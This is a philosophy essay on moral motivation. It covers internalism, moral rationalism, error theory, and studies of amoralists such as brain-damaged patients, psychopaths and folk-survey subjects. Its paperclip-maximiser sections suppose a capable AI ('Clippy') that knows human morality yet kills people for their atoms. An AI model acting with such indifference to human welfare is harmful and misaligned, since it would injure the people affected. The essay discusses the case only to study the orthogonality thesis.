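Arbital argues against the universal-persuasion thesis, which holds that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade anyone who isn't making a clear mistake, and that an argument that can't do this must rest on some private or selfish consideration. "Persuade" has to mean more than "get to agree", since someone could accept every step of an argument and still act as before. David Pearce, who argued with Yudkowsky about the suffering of cows, holds a view of this kind. An agent who followed a valid moral argument, made no mistake and still didn't care would refute the thesis.

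In its unconditional form, judgement internalism says that anyone who judges an act to be wrong is necessarily motivated, at least slightly, not to do it. C. L. Stevenson held a similar view, that recognising a thing as good always makes us more inclined to favour it. Unconditional judgement internalism is consistent with people giving in to temptation, because a stronger motivation can outweigh a weaker one. A counterexample would be an *amoralist*, who sincerely judges that an act is wrong but has no motivation at all to avoid it.

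Severe depression seems able to remove someone's motivation without changing their moral opinions, so most internalists add a condition. Michael Smith holds that people who judge an act right are either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Refuting this would take a fully rational amoralist, someone who judges an act right but isn't motivated to do it. Other internalists claim only that psychologically normal people are motivated by their moral judgements. Strandberg and Björklund's *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* calls an even weaker version communal internalism. It requires only that the person belong to a society where moral judgements generally come with motivation.

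Existence internalism is about what it takes for there to be a reason or a value. Bernard Williams thought that you have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from your present motivations, could lead you to want to do it. In his example, Owen Wingrave's father insists that Owen has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If no sound deliberation could get him from his present motivations to wanting to enlist, Williams thought, the father's claim is false. This thesis would be false if someone had a reason that no such deliberation could make them care about.

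Moral rationalism is the claim that moral requirements give every rational agent a reason to comply, whatever the agent wants. It is not about motivation. Smith and Christine Korsgaard both defend versions of it. Philippa Foot rejected it in 1972 by comparing morality to etiquette, whose rules apply to people who don't care about them but don't seem to give those people any reason to obey. If Foot is right, a rational person could do something wrong while having no reason to do otherwise.

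Together, the last two theses imply something very similar to universal persuasion:

1. Every rational agent is morally required not to kill for fun.
2. Anyone who is morally required to do something has a reason to do it (moral rationalism).
3. Anyone who has a reason to do something could come to want to do it through sound deliberation (existence internalism).
4. So sound deliberation could lead every rational agent to want not to kill for fun.

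EV's defenders must accept something like the first premise, since the speaker's word "wrong" applies to killings by Babyeaters and machines as much as to killings by humans. If some rational agents would never care, EV's defenders must therefore reject moral rationalism or existence internalism, though it isn't clear from Arbital's label which one.

### The paperclip maximiser

Arbital's argument against universal persuasion uses the paperclip-maximising AI, which it calls Clippy. Set out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

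1. There could be an agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, knows every fact and makes no error in reasoning.
2. No moral argument would change what this agent does.
3. So if a valid moral argument must move every mind that makes no mistake, no moral argument is valid.
4. Some moral arguments are valid.
5. So a valid moral argument need not move every mind that makes no mistake.

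Clippy can predict very accurately what humans will say about right and wrong. It knows that it is doing what we call murder, but it doesn't choose its actions by human moral standards.

Arbital describes three options. We can give up the intuition behind the universal-persuasion thesis, accept that Clippy doesn't care about injustice, and conclude that its indifference gives us no information about what is just. We can keep the intuition and reject the fourth premise, which means there are no valid moral arguments. Or we can say that all reasonable minds must agree that paperclips are pointless, even though Clippy shows no defect in its knowledge or planning.

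Arbital recommends the first option and calls the second self-defeating, because "There are no valid moral arguments" wouldn't change Clippy's behaviour either. This objection doesn't work, because the universal-persuasion thesis sets a standard for moral arguments, and an error theorist's argument that morality is an illusion isn't a moral argument, so it can be sound without influencing Clippy. A better reason to reject the second option is that we are more confident that some moral arguments are good, such as the argument that slavery is wrong because of what it does to slaves, than that good arguments must work on everyone.

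The third option covers several replies. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a companion entry that calls the rejected view "universalist moral internalism", separates them. Someone might say that Clippy isn't really intelligent, that it doesn't truly understand what rightness is, or that some flaw in its mind would make it worse at getting things done. The last reply is a prediction that we could test by seeing what such a machine can do. The other two need an account of intelligence or understanding under which a mind could predict everything correctly and still lack something.

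### What counts as a mistake

The first premise depends on the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states this as the claim that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants.

Arbital supports it with a story about aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a lot of them without special difficulty, by asking how many paperclips each plan would produce and which plans would produce many. These are questions of fact, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer them just as well as we could. Thinking about its goal wouldn't make it kinder, because it would predict that a kinder version of itself would make fewer paperclips, and so would decide not to become one.

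This is a good argument that a very capable paperclip maximiser is possible. But by "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He says that orthogonality could be true even if moral facts necessarily motivated everyone who fully understood them, because an agent might plan brilliantly and still lack some faculty needed to understand moral facts fully.

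Bostrom illustrates the difference between intelligence and rationality with a case from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pains on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. The man may be excellent at planning, but Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit is right.

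So orthogonality gives us an agent that makes no mistakes about the world or about how to get what it wants, but the argument against universal persuasion needs an agent that makes no mistakes of any kind. To treat the first agent as the second, Yudkowsky has to assume that nobody can be mistaken in what they want for its own sake, which rationalists deny. Korsgaard made a general version of this point in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). If a consideration fails to move someone, it may not be a reason, or the person may be irrational, and we can't tell which until we know what rationality requires.

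Arbital calls the third option a word game. It points out that if an agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that collect a star's energy, refusing to call its goals "reasonable" won't make it less powerful. This is true, and it matters to anyone thinking of building such an agent. But Parfit thinks the man is mistaken about what to care about, not that he will have trouble carrying out his plans for Tuesday. Examining the man's planning skills can't show whether Parfit is right.

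Rationalists still need to explain what Clippy's mistake is. Clippy seems to meet Smith's standard of true beliefs and coherent desires very well, since one desire explains everything it does. Smith can reply that fully rational agents would converge, so if Clippy still disagrees with us after ideal deliberation, one of us must still be irrational. But if they wouldn't converge, he is left with something like Arbital's second option. In later work he tries to show that any ideal agent must want not to interfere with anyone's exercise of their rational capacities. He starts from an agent's need to rely on its own reasoning at later times. The hard step is extending this to other agents' reasoning, since Clippy can apparently rely on its own future reasoning without caring about ours.

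Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from our ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. We need a reason to answer yes. She argues that when we treat our ends as worth pursuing, we commit ourselves to valuing our capacity to choose ends, and therefore the same capacity in other people. As Arbital describes it, Clippy never steps back in this way. Even when it rewrites its own program, it considers only which version would lead to the most paperclips. Korsgaard could therefore say that Clippy isn't the kind of agent her argument is about.

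This would save a version of the universal-persuasion thesis restricted to reflective agents, though it isn't clear how much of the thesis would be left. David Enoch has asked why we should care whether we are agents in the special sense that such arguments use, when we could be "shmagents", who are similar but lack the moral commitments. A machine that knew everything and achieved all its goals wouldn't regard its lack of Korsgaard's kind of reflection as a loss.

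Yudkowsky's argument works well against anyone who thinks enough information and logic would make every mind good, but it relies on a view of rationality that Smith and Korsgaard reject.

### What the argument leaves untouched

Even if the argument works, Clippy might not refute any of the other theses:

| Thesis | Who would refute it | Is Clippy an example? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal persuasion | Someone who makes no mistake and isn't moved by a valid moral argument | Yes, if nobody can be mistaken in their final goals |
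| Unconditional judgement internalism | Someone who judges an act wrong and has no motivation against it | Only if Clippy makes moral judgements |
| Judgement internalism conditional on rationality | A fully rational person who does the same | Only if it makes moral judgements and is fully rational |
| Existence internalism | Someone with a reason that no sound deliberation could make them care about | Only if it has a reason to spare us |
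| Moral rationalism | A rational agent with no reason to do what morality requires | Only if it is rational and has no reason to spare us |

If Clippy is rational and morality requires it to spare us, one of the theses in the last two rows must be false, but we can't tell which from its behaviour.

Arbital's description of Clippy is favourable to judgement internalism. Clippy ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips, and this ranking isn't its opinion about what is right. When it takes someone apart for their atoms, it isn't judging that their life has little value. If Clippy makes no moral judgements, it can't be a counterexample to a claim about people who do. Arbital notes that most modern philosophers who call themselves internalists mean something about the speaker's own motivation.

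EV makes this reply harder to give than it looks. According to EV, when you say that murder is wrong, you are talking about the output of a certain function. Clippy knows both the function and its output. If believing that murder is wrong just means believing something about this output, then Clippy is a perfect amoralist, since it believes that murder is wrong but has no motivation to avoid murder.

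Defenders of EV can avoid this by saying that judging an act wrong requires using the function to guide your choices, as well as having the right belief about it. Jackson and Pettit similarly distinguished holding a moral belief intellectually from holding it as a matter of habit. But then EV's cognitivism covers only the part of moral judgement that Clippy shares with us. EV by itself doesn't determine which account is correct, so its rejection of universal persuasion leaves judgement internalism open.

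### EV and existence internalism

Despite its label, EV looks like a form of existence internalism. If something is right in your sense of the word, your own extrapolated decision-making favours it. So an act can't be right in that sense if you would remain indifferent to it however much you learned.

Peter Railton built a similar guarantee into his account of a person's good. He thought something can't be good for you if it wouldn't attract you at all even when you were rational and well informed, because it would be too alien to count as your good. EV connects rightness to the person who asks about it in the same kind of way.

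Once "right" is rigid, EV doesn't guarantee this connection for every possible agent, as existence internalism requires. If you took the thorough version of the murder pill, secret murder would still be wrong in your present sense of the word, but no amount of knowledge, argument or self-understanding would lead the altered you to care. The guarantee holds for you as you actually are. You can know this from the meaning of "right", just as you can know from the meaning of "metre" that the stick in Paris is a metre long, but neither is a necessary truth.

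EV is also not existence internalist about the people we judge, except when we judge ourselves. Williams's thesis ties a reason to the motivations of the person who has to act on it, whereas EV ties rightness to the speaker. When you say that Clippy acts wrongly, whether your statement is true depends on your extrapolated volition, and nothing about Clippy's motivations could make it false.

This makes sense for rightness, since we think the murder pill leaves murder wrong, but it would be a bad way to define what is good for someone. Suppose Mia loves music and would want more of it after any amount of reflection. If she had been born with a brain that hears music as noise, a rigid definition of "good for Mia" would still make concerts good for her, however much she hated them. We don't think she should have to sit through them, and this is the alien kind of good that Railton wanted to exclude.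 His theory therefore needs a connection to the person's motivations in each imagined situation, while EV cannot have one.

The remaining guarantee is about the speaker at the time of speaking. James Dreier's *Internalism and Speaker Relativism* (1990) defends a related view, that the content of moral words depends on the speaker's motivations. This helps explain why moral judgements normally motivate the people who make them. EV connects moral judgement to motivation more weakly, because the connection goes through an improved version of the speaker. For example, the man who wants revenge on the Capulets may have no motivation at all to pursue what he would want after a long talk about it.

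Smith's theory suggests how to fill this gap. He argues that if you believe you would want yourself to do something if you were fully rational, but have no desire to do it, your beliefs and desires don't fit together. A rational person would therefore tend to acquire the desire. If Smith is right, and if we can treat EV's improvements as making a person more rational, then EV supports judgement internalism *conditional on rationality*. Arbital's description of EV as externalist would still be correct, but only about universal persuasion.

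### The amoralist and the fetishism argument

David Brink used the amoralist against judgement internalism in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). We seem able to imagine someone who knows what morality requires and asks "Why should I care?" Brink thinks we should take this question seriously, but judgement internalists have to say that nobody could really be in that position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist as apparently rational and strong-willed. This matters because Smith could explain away an amoralist who was confused or depressed.

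The usual reply comes from R. M. Hare, who suggested that amoralists use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, so that when they call an act "wrong" they mean that other people call it wrong. Brink answers that we can imagine an amoralist who thinks that some requirements really are moral requirements, not just that society treats them that way. An amoralist might even think that most people are mistaken about what morality requires.

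Smith compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has learned to use colour words reliably with the help of a machine attached to her skin. Some people will say she makes real judgements about colour, and others will say she lacks the concepts because she can't have the experiences. Pointing to her reliability can't settle the dispute, since both sides accept that she uses the words reliably. Smith thinks the amoralist's fluent use of moral language similarly doesn't show that the amoralist makes moral judgements.

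Smith offers a different argument for internalism, which doesn't rely on intuitions about the amoralist. Suppose you have decided to vote for a libertarian party, and a friend convinces you that you ought to vote for the social democrats instead. If you are a good and strong-willed person, your motivation will change too. Smith asks what explains this reliable connection between moral judgment and motivation.

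Internalists can say that moral judgement motivates by its nature, at least in rational people, so when your judgement changes, your motivation changes too. Externalists have to add a desire to explain this, and it can't be a desire for any particular policy, because your opinions about policies are what changed. Smith thinks the only candidate is a desire to do what is right, *whatever that turns out to be*. But then you would care about honesty, your children or the welfare of strangers only because these things happened to be right, whereas good people care about them directly. Smith says that someone who cared only about doing what is right would have a moral fetish.

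Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied in *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999). She accepts that a desire to be moral can explain the change in motivation, but denies that it has to be a person's only moral motive or replace the others. It can exist alongside a person's love for their children, and it can lead them to develop a new concern that they then hold for its own sake. For example, someone might stop buying eggs from caged hens because they have become convinced that it is wrong, and only later start to care about the hens. This does not seem fetishistic. A general wish to do the right thing is useful when our moral opinions change before our feelings do.

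EV gives people a reason to value a concern for doing whatever is right, because it implies that we don't fully know what is right. Arbital gives the example of a trustworthy AI that tells you you wouldn't want to eat cows if you thought about it for a while. If you stop eating beef before hearing the arguments, you are acting on that concern. Smith's argument seems to show only that a good person needs other concerns too, and externalists can accept that.

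### Brain damage and psychopathy

Adina Roskies thinks that there are real amoralists. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), she argues that belief-internalism, the claim that moral beliefs are intrinsically motivating, is either false or too weak to be interesting. Her counterexamples are people with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, who can answer moral questions much as other people do but often behave badly and lack normal emotional responses.

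In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) proposes that we need the ventromedial frontal cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. Adults who suffer damage to it keep their moral beliefs but lose the connection between those beliefs and the systems that produce emotion and motivation. She compares them to patients with damage to the hippocampus, who can't form new memories of facts but still remember what they learned before the injury. Her account also explains why people who have had ventromedial damage since early childhood fail to learn moral concepts at all.

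Michael Cholbi objected that the patients might only be reasoning hypothetically. They could know that if enslaving people is wrong, then selling them is wrong, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies answered that they also say yes when asked whether it is wrong to sell human beings, and that answer doesn't follow from the conditional alone. This is a good reply to Cholbi, but it doesn't exclude Hare's suggestion that the patients are reporting what other people think. Cholbi had agreed with Roskies that they weren't doing this, so she didn't need to argue the point against him.

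The evidence that the patients' moral judgement is intact is also weaker than it first seemed. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent*, found that the patients make abnormal judgements about failed attempts to harm people. Leary, in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017), disputes what Roskies concludes from the neuropsychological evidence. If the damage turned out to weaken both the patients' moral judgement and their motivation, internalists could say that this is what they would expect.

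The patients also make poor decisions about their own lives. Jasser takes this to show that the problem affects motivation by normative judgements in general, including prudential ones. Smith can then say that the patients aren't fully practically rational, so they don't refute his version of internalism. Roskies would answer that this makes Smith's claim too weak to be interesting. That objection seems unfair as long as Smith can explain practical rationality without mentioning moral motivation, and the patients' reckless personal decisions suggest that he can.

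Psychopaths are the other standard example. Researchers often test their moral understanding by asking whether an act would be acceptable if an authority allowed it. Children as young as three say talking in class would be fine if the teacher permitted it, but hitting people would still be wrong. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychopaths in a small study by James Blair tended not to make this distinction, and said nearly every kind of rule-breaking would be wrong even if an authority allowed it. If that is typical, psychopaths lack a normal grasp of morality, and internalists needn't count them as making moral judgements.

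However, some of Blair's subjects may have been trying to impress the researchers by condemning everything. A later study, *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), made this harder by using a forced-choice version of the test. Among 109 imprisoned offenders, the total psychopathy score didn't predict how well they told the two kinds of wrong apart. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a similar split between what people choose and what they judge to be right.

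These results suggest that many psychopaths can classify acts correctly, but someone who only knows what society disapproves of could do that too. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study that asked some participants what they personally found acceptable and others what society would find acceptable. Psychopathic traits seemed to be related to both kinds of answer. So the research hasn't given us a clear case of someone who makes a sincere moral judgement, rather than reporting other people's, and has no motivation at all to act on it.

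### What non-philosophers think about Anna

Philosophers on both sides claim that ordinary speakers share their intuitions about amoralists. Shaun Nichols tested this by describing John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Of 26 undergraduates, 85% said that John really understands that it is wrong. But *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2014) reports a word-for-word repeat of the study with 93 people online, in which only 48% said so.

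Strandberg and Björklund asked 176 people, nearly all students, about Anna, a woman who watches a television programme about a famine and isn't at all motivated to give money. They asked whether it *could* be the case that she thinks she is morally required to give. In the basic version of the story, 76% said yes. The figure was 79% when the story added that Anna was mentally healthy, 79% when she was deeply depressed, 60% when she was apathetic and 42% when she was a psychopath.

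This is evidence against unconditional internalism, and it doesn't fit conditional internalism either. If people thought that only something like illness could separate moral judgement from motivation, they should have been more willing to say yes about the depressed Anna than about the healthy one. In a follow-up study, 81% said that a whole society could have moral opinions that never motivated anybody, which counts against communal internalism.

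Strandberg and Björklund were also on the team behind the 2014 paper, which found almost the opposite. The team thought "could it be the case" was a poor question because people may have taken it to ask whether anything they had read ruled the possibility out. They used a new story in which Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children. She classes not taking it as "morally wrong" but doesn't have the slightest impulse to take it. The team then asked whether she understands, or believes, that it is wrong. They varied the explanation for her indifference and, for comparison, included a version in which she feels some motivation but prefers the colour of the other phone.

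| What people read about Anna | Said she understands it is wrong | Said she believes it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She feels torn, and later guilty | 85% | 80% |
| A personal crisis has made her listless | 81% | 70% |
| She has no empathy | 76% | 46% |
| She only goes by what most people call "wrong" | 51% | 45% |
| No explanation for her indifference | 55% | 36% |

Each figure comes from a separate group of between 33 and 88 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. People were much readier to say that the Anna without empathy understands that her choice is wrong than that she believes it, so Nichols's question about understanding probably made externalism look more popular than it is. They were about as likely to say that Anna believes it is wrong when she is going by other people's opinions as when she lacks empathy. So even people who say that she believes it may not mean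 that she has made a moral judgement of her own. When asked whether Anna *herself thinks* it is wrong, 49% said yes about the Anna without empathy, but only 20% did about the one who goes by other people's opinions.

Björnsson and colleagues tentatively conclude that most people have an internalist understanding of moral belief. They admit that their results don't refute externalism. The 36% in the bottom row are a problem for internalists, who claim that moral judgement without motivation is *impossible*, because it is hard to argue that so many fluent speakers don't know what "believes it is wrong" means.

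The team's own hypothesis is that people assume by default that a moral judgement comes with some motivation, and are more willing to make an exception if they know what has gone wrong. This explains the pattern better than either strict view. Jackson and Pettit's output clauses have the same form, since they describe only a tendency to avoid acts one believes are wrong.

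## Whether moral realism requires internalism

The experiments about Anna concern how a moral judgement affects the person who makes it, while moral realism concerns whether any such judgement is true. Philosophers have often argued from one to the other, although the two questions seem separate. In 2013 Yudkowsky refused to call himself a realist because he thought no fact could motivate every mind.

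### Smith's triad

Smith begins *The Moral Problem* with three claims that are plausible one at a time but seem inconsistent together. In simplified form, they are:

- *Cognitivism.* Moral judgements are beliefs about matters of fact.
- *Judgement internalism.* Anyone who judges an act right necessarily has some motivation to do it.
- *The Humean claim*, after David Hume. Motivation requires a desire, and no belief necessarily brings a desire with it. The belief that there is beer in the refrigerator sends you to the kitchen only if you want beer.

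Suppose you judge that it is right to keep a promise. According to cognitivism, your judgement is a belief. According to judgement internalism, you can't have this belief without some motivation to keep the promise, and according to the Humean claim, that motivation requires a desire. So your belief necessarily brings a desire with it, but according to the Humean claim, no belief does.

Non-cognitivists avoid the problem by giving up cognitivism. If "Stealing is wrong" expresses a feeling against stealing, we would expect that people who sincerely say it tend not to steal. The argument for this view, usually credited to Hume, is that moral opinions move us to act and beliefs alone can't, so moral opinions aren't beliefs. Zangwill points out that the argument assumes internalism, so an externalist can reject its first premise.

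Richard Boyd, Brink and Railton are realists who reject judgement internalism. They think believing stealing is wrong will motivate you if you also want to avoid doing wrong, or care about the people you would steal from. Most people do, but the belief itself doesn't guarantee that they will.

John McDowell rejects the Humean claim. Suppose two guests at a party notice that a friend is miserable, and only one of them wants to comfort him. A Humean can say that the guests have the same beliefs and different desires. McDowell thinks that the unmoved guest doesn't see the situation as a kind person would, and that seeing it that way is enough to explain why the other guest goes over to comfort him. We can say that she wants to comfort her friend, but she couldn't lose this desire and still see the situation in the same way. McDowell then has to say what the unmoved guest fails to see, since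 that guest may be able to describe the friend's misery accurately.

Smith tries to keep all three claims by restricting judgement internalism to people who are practically rational. On his analysis, a moral judgement is a belief about what you would want if you were fully rational. A depressed person can have this belief without the corresponding desire, so the two are still distinct, as the Humean claim requires. They go together in rational people only because such people's desires cohere with their beliefs.

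This preserves less of Hume than it might seem to. Many Humeans also think that reasoning can produce a new desire only from an older one, as when wanting coffee makes you want to find a café. Smith thinks a belief about what you would want can produce a desire without an older one. A strict Humean may insist that your tendency to be coherent is itself a desire, in which case externalists can accept the whole explanation. Smith can answer that people also drop beliefs when they notice a contradiction, and it would be odd to say they do this only because they *want* to be consistent.

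Nothing in the triad concerns whether any moral judgement is true. An error theorist thinks that moral judgements are false beliefs, and has just as much trouble explaining how false beliefs could necessarily motivate people. Philosophers have also defended realism with and without judgement internalism, and anti-realists can take either side too:

| | Accepts judgement internalism | Rejects it |
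|---|---|---|
| Realist | McDowell | Boyd, Brink, Railton |
| Not a realist | Ayer, Stevenson | An error theorist who thinks that amoralists are possible |

If all four combinations are coherent, realism and judgement internalism are logically independent, so neither implies the other or its denial. The same is true of minimal realism, which adds to cognitivism only the claim that some moral sentences are true. An argument that realism requires a link with motivation needs a further premise about what a moral fact would have to be like.

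### Mackie's premise

J. L. Mackie supplied such a premise in *Ethics* (1977). He considers a man who wonders whether taking part in research on germ warfare would be wrong. The man may already know how he feels about the research and what his society allows, but he wants to know something about the research itself, and he expects to learn from the answer what to do.

Mackie thinks that ordinary moral judgements claim to report facts of this kind, which hold independently of us and also tell us how to act. If there were an objective good, anyone who knew about it would pursue it, whatever they happened to want beforehand, because it would have "to-be-pursuedness" built into it. His argument, usually called the argument from queerness, runs roughly as follows:

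1. Moral judgements ascribe properties that are objective and that, by themselves, direct and motivate anyone who recognises them.
2. Such properties would be utterly unlike anything else we know of, and we would need a special faculty to detect them, so we have good reason to think that nothing has them.
3. So the moral judgements that ascribe these properties are all false.

To "direct" people, a fact must give them a reason to act, which is different from motivating them. A hypnotic pattern might motivate everyone without giving anyone a reason, and people can ignore a reason they have. Richard Garner, in *On the Genuine Queerness of Moral Properties and Facts* (1990), thinks moral facts are strange because of their authority. He finds it hard to make sense of a demand that nobody makes. Even if Brink is right that moral facts needn't motivate anyone, they are still supposed to require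 things of us. On Garner's view, a fact that required nothing wouldn't be what people mean when they call an act wrong.

Richard Joyce illustrates this authority in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) with Celadus, an unwilling gladiator. The rules of the arena forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes, and they apply to Celadus even though he never agreed to them and doesn't care about them. But if throwing sand would save his life, the rules don't seem to give him any real reason not to. Joyce thinks moral requirements are supposed to be different. When we tell a murderer that he mustn't kill, we think he has a reason to obey, and we don't take this back when we learn that killing would serve all his purposes. Since Joyce thinks no requirement has this kind of authority over everybody, he concludes that moral judgements are untrue.

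### Is practical force a non-negotiable part of morality?

The disputed premise is that a moral fact *must* have such force. People may well believe that it does, but they once believed that whales were fish, and giving up that belief didn't show that there were no whales. Kalf (2013), in *Moral Error Theory*, calls a commitment non-negotiable if we can't deny it without changing the subject. Being unmarried, for example, is a non-negotiable part of being a bachelor. Mackie, Garner and Joyce need moral authority to be non-negotiable in the same way.

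We could use translation to test whether universal authority is essential to the concept of wrongness. Suppose that explorers find a people who use the word *dako* for killing, cheating and cruelty, criticise one another for doing *dako* things, and teach their children not to do them. When asked whether a traveller with no sympathy or fear of punishment has any reason to avoid what is *dako*, they say, "No, why would he?" If we would still translate *dako* as "wrong", universal authority is not essential to the concept. If we would choose a weaker translation, such as "against our customs", it may be. However, people who disagree about whether wrongness requires universal authority are likely to disagree about the translation for the same reasons.

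Another test is what people do when they lose a belief about where moral authority comes from. Many people who thought acts were wrong because God forbids them have stopped believing in God, and they usually still think murder is wrong. This suggests that God's command was never part of what they meant by "wrong", even if they would once have said it was. Joyce can answer that these people gave up one explanation of moral authority but kept their belief in the authority itself. A better test would be a large group of people who stopped believing that morality gives everyone reasons, but there doesn't seem to be such a group.

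Studies of ordinary speakers can help test the motivational part of Mackie's premise. The answers about Anna count against the idea that everybody who understands the word "wrong" treats motivation as essential. But they don't bear on Joyce's claim, because someone can think that Anna has a reason to help and is ignoring it.

Kalf, who defends error theory, thinks it is highly problematic to defend the premise in the usual way, by saying that it follows from our moral *concepts* and that any competent speaker could therefore work it out. He thinks error theorists do better to treat moral authority as something moral statements presuppose, as "Ann has stopped smoking" presupposes that Ann used to smoke. But he recommends a different route, on which moral statements commit us to authority because of what morality is, whether or not speakers can see this by reflecting on their concepts. Talk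 about water similarly commits us to hydrogen, though people used the word "water" competently before anyone had heard of hydrogen. This makes the premise harder to refute by asking people what they mean, but also harder to establish. Chemists could find the hydrogen by studying water, but it isn't clear what we could study to find out what morality is if nothing is right or wrong.

### The externalist realists' answer

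In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*, Brink answers the motivational version of Mackie's argument by denying that moral facts have to motivate anyone. If they don't, they needn't be strange. They could be facts about what helps people live well, and our interest in them would depend on our psychology.

Ordinary psychology explains a lot of that interest. Almost everyone who believes that a mushroom is poisonous avoids eating it. Their desire to live explains this, so nobody concludes that poisonous mushrooms have "not-to-be-eatenness" built into them. In the same way, most people feel sympathy, want others to think well of them, and grew up among adults who rewarded kindness and punished cruelty. If wrong acts are mostly acts that hurt people, we should expect most people who believe an act is wrong to be reluctant to do it.

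Boyd gives sympathy a larger role in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). He thinks moral goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and tend to support each other, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. To learn what other people need, we usually have to imagine ourselves in their place, which also makes normal humans care about them. So sympathy tends to produce both moral knowledge and moral motivation. Someone who felt no sympathy would probably be bad at recognising moral facts as well as indifferent to them. Boyd claims this only about humans, not about every possible mind.

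Railton defines rightness in terms of everybody's interests and tries to show that facts about rightness could have effects in the world. If a society's rules ignore the interests of one group, its members are likely to become discontented and protest, which pressures the society to take more interests into account. Moral facts could therefore help to explain history without having any intrinsic power to motivate people. Railton accepts that a rational person might have no reason to do what is right, but denies that this would release them from the obligation.

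These answers seem to defeat the motivational version of Mackie's argument, but they are much less effective against Joyce. He cares about reasons, and there the comparison with mushrooms fails. We may agree that the poison gives somebody who doesn't want to live no reason to avoid the mushroom, but we don't usually say that the suffering of a murderer's victims gives him no reason to stop if he doesn't care about them. Externalist realists can reply, as Foot did when she compared morality to etiquette, that we are wrong about this. That reply is coherent, but it asks people to revise a belief that Joyce thinks they can't revise while still talking about morality.

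Realists can also accept that moral facts have practical force and deny that this is strange. In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), McDowell compares values to colours. A thing is red partly because it looks red to normal observers, and we don't conclude that redness is an illusion. Values also involve our responses, except that a value *merits* the response. On this view, Mackie asks the impossible of realists when he requires the force of moral facts to be independent of every human sensibility. But a realist who accepts McDowell's answer has to give up some of the independence that stance-independent realists want and explain "merits", which is itself a normative word.

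### Jackson and Pettit on motivation

Jackson and Pettit's functionalist analysis of moral words works whether the connection between moral belief and behaviour is conceptual, as some philosophers think, or merely common, as others do. Their output clauses, which describe this connection, can accommodate either view. In these terms, Mackie insists on one very demanding output clause and then finds that no property satisfies it.

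*Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation* takes a position closer to internalism than this neutrality suggests. It keeps cognitivism because moral judgements are responsive to evidence, logic and reasoning in their own right. It holds that non-cognitivists can't say the same of feelings and desires. It also tries to explain why it is no accident that moral judgements regularly motivate people.

Van Roojen explains why this is difficult for them. If wanting what is right is part of what picks rightness out, that could explain why fully informed people would want it. But the connection between moral judgement and motivation is supposed to hold for ordinary people too, even when their judgements are false. Someone who wrongly believes that duelling is right is usually motivated to duel. Duelling doesn't have the property that fills the rightness role, so that property can't supply the motivation.

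This is why Jackson and Pettit look for the motivation in how people hold moral beliefs, and distinguish habitual from merely intellectual belief. The habits include treating similar cases alike, counting an option's fairness in its favour, and wanting and choosing what seems right. Van Roojen notes that ideal belief would involve both the understanding and the habits, but that either is enough to have the belief.

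Jackson and Pettit keep cognitivism, but restrict judgement internalism to beliefs that people hold through habit. They reject the Humean claim for those beliefs, since having them partly consists in tending to want certain things. This explains why amoralists seem possible and also strange. A critic can object that the guarantee of motivation is trivial, because Jackson and Pettit include motivation in their description of the habit. This matters for the patients with ventromedial damage. If they keep the habits of inference but lose the habits of choice, we could say that they have half of the belief, or that they have all of it and lack motivation. It is hard to see what would decide between these descriptions.

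Moral realism doesn't depend on the choice between internalism and externalism. A person's habits explain why a moral belief motivates them, and this explanation works equally well whether the belief is true or false.

### Yudkowsky's conditional

On EV, as on the accounts of Boyd, Brink and Railton, a mind could know every moral fact and remain indifferent. But whether moral facts motivate the speaker is less a matter of luck on EV than on Railton's account, because the speaker's own concerns help determine what "right" refers to. Mackie required moral facts to be the same for everyone and to motivate everyone. Railton keeps the first requirement but gives up much of the second. EV preserves much of the link to motivation, at least for the speaker, but moral facts are then the same for everyone only if people's extrapolations agree.

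In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed reserving "moral realism" for the view that some facts would motivate any mind that knew them. This definition would exclude all of these theories. He thought that view fairly described how things seem to someone like Pearce, who holds that happiness just *is* desirable and that anyone who really understood it would be drawn to it.

Yudkowsky also offered an explanation of why it seems this way. When your brain represents a feeling as desirable, it is partly representing its own tendency to pursue that feeling. If you then use empathy to imagine another mind that fully understands the feeling, you imagine that mind with the same tendency, and conclude that understanding the feeling must motivate. Pearce replied that bliss and desire can occur separately in the brain, since some drugs seem to produce pleasure without a desire for anything further. This is a problem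 for Yudkowsky's explanation, which treats the desirability of happiness as a representation of our motivation to pursue it. But it is at least as big a problem for Pearce, because if someone can feel bliss without being motivated to pursue it, it is hard to see why merely knowing about bliss would have to motivate anyone.

Another participant tried to argue more directly from realism to motivation. If harming cows really is bad, an agent who wants true beliefs will believe that it is bad, and people who believe that an act is bad shouldn't do it. Clippy can accept all of this and believe that harming cows is bad, and it may even be true that Clippy shouldn't harm them. But to conclude that Clippy *won't* harm them, we need to assume judgement internalism, which is the thesis in dispute.

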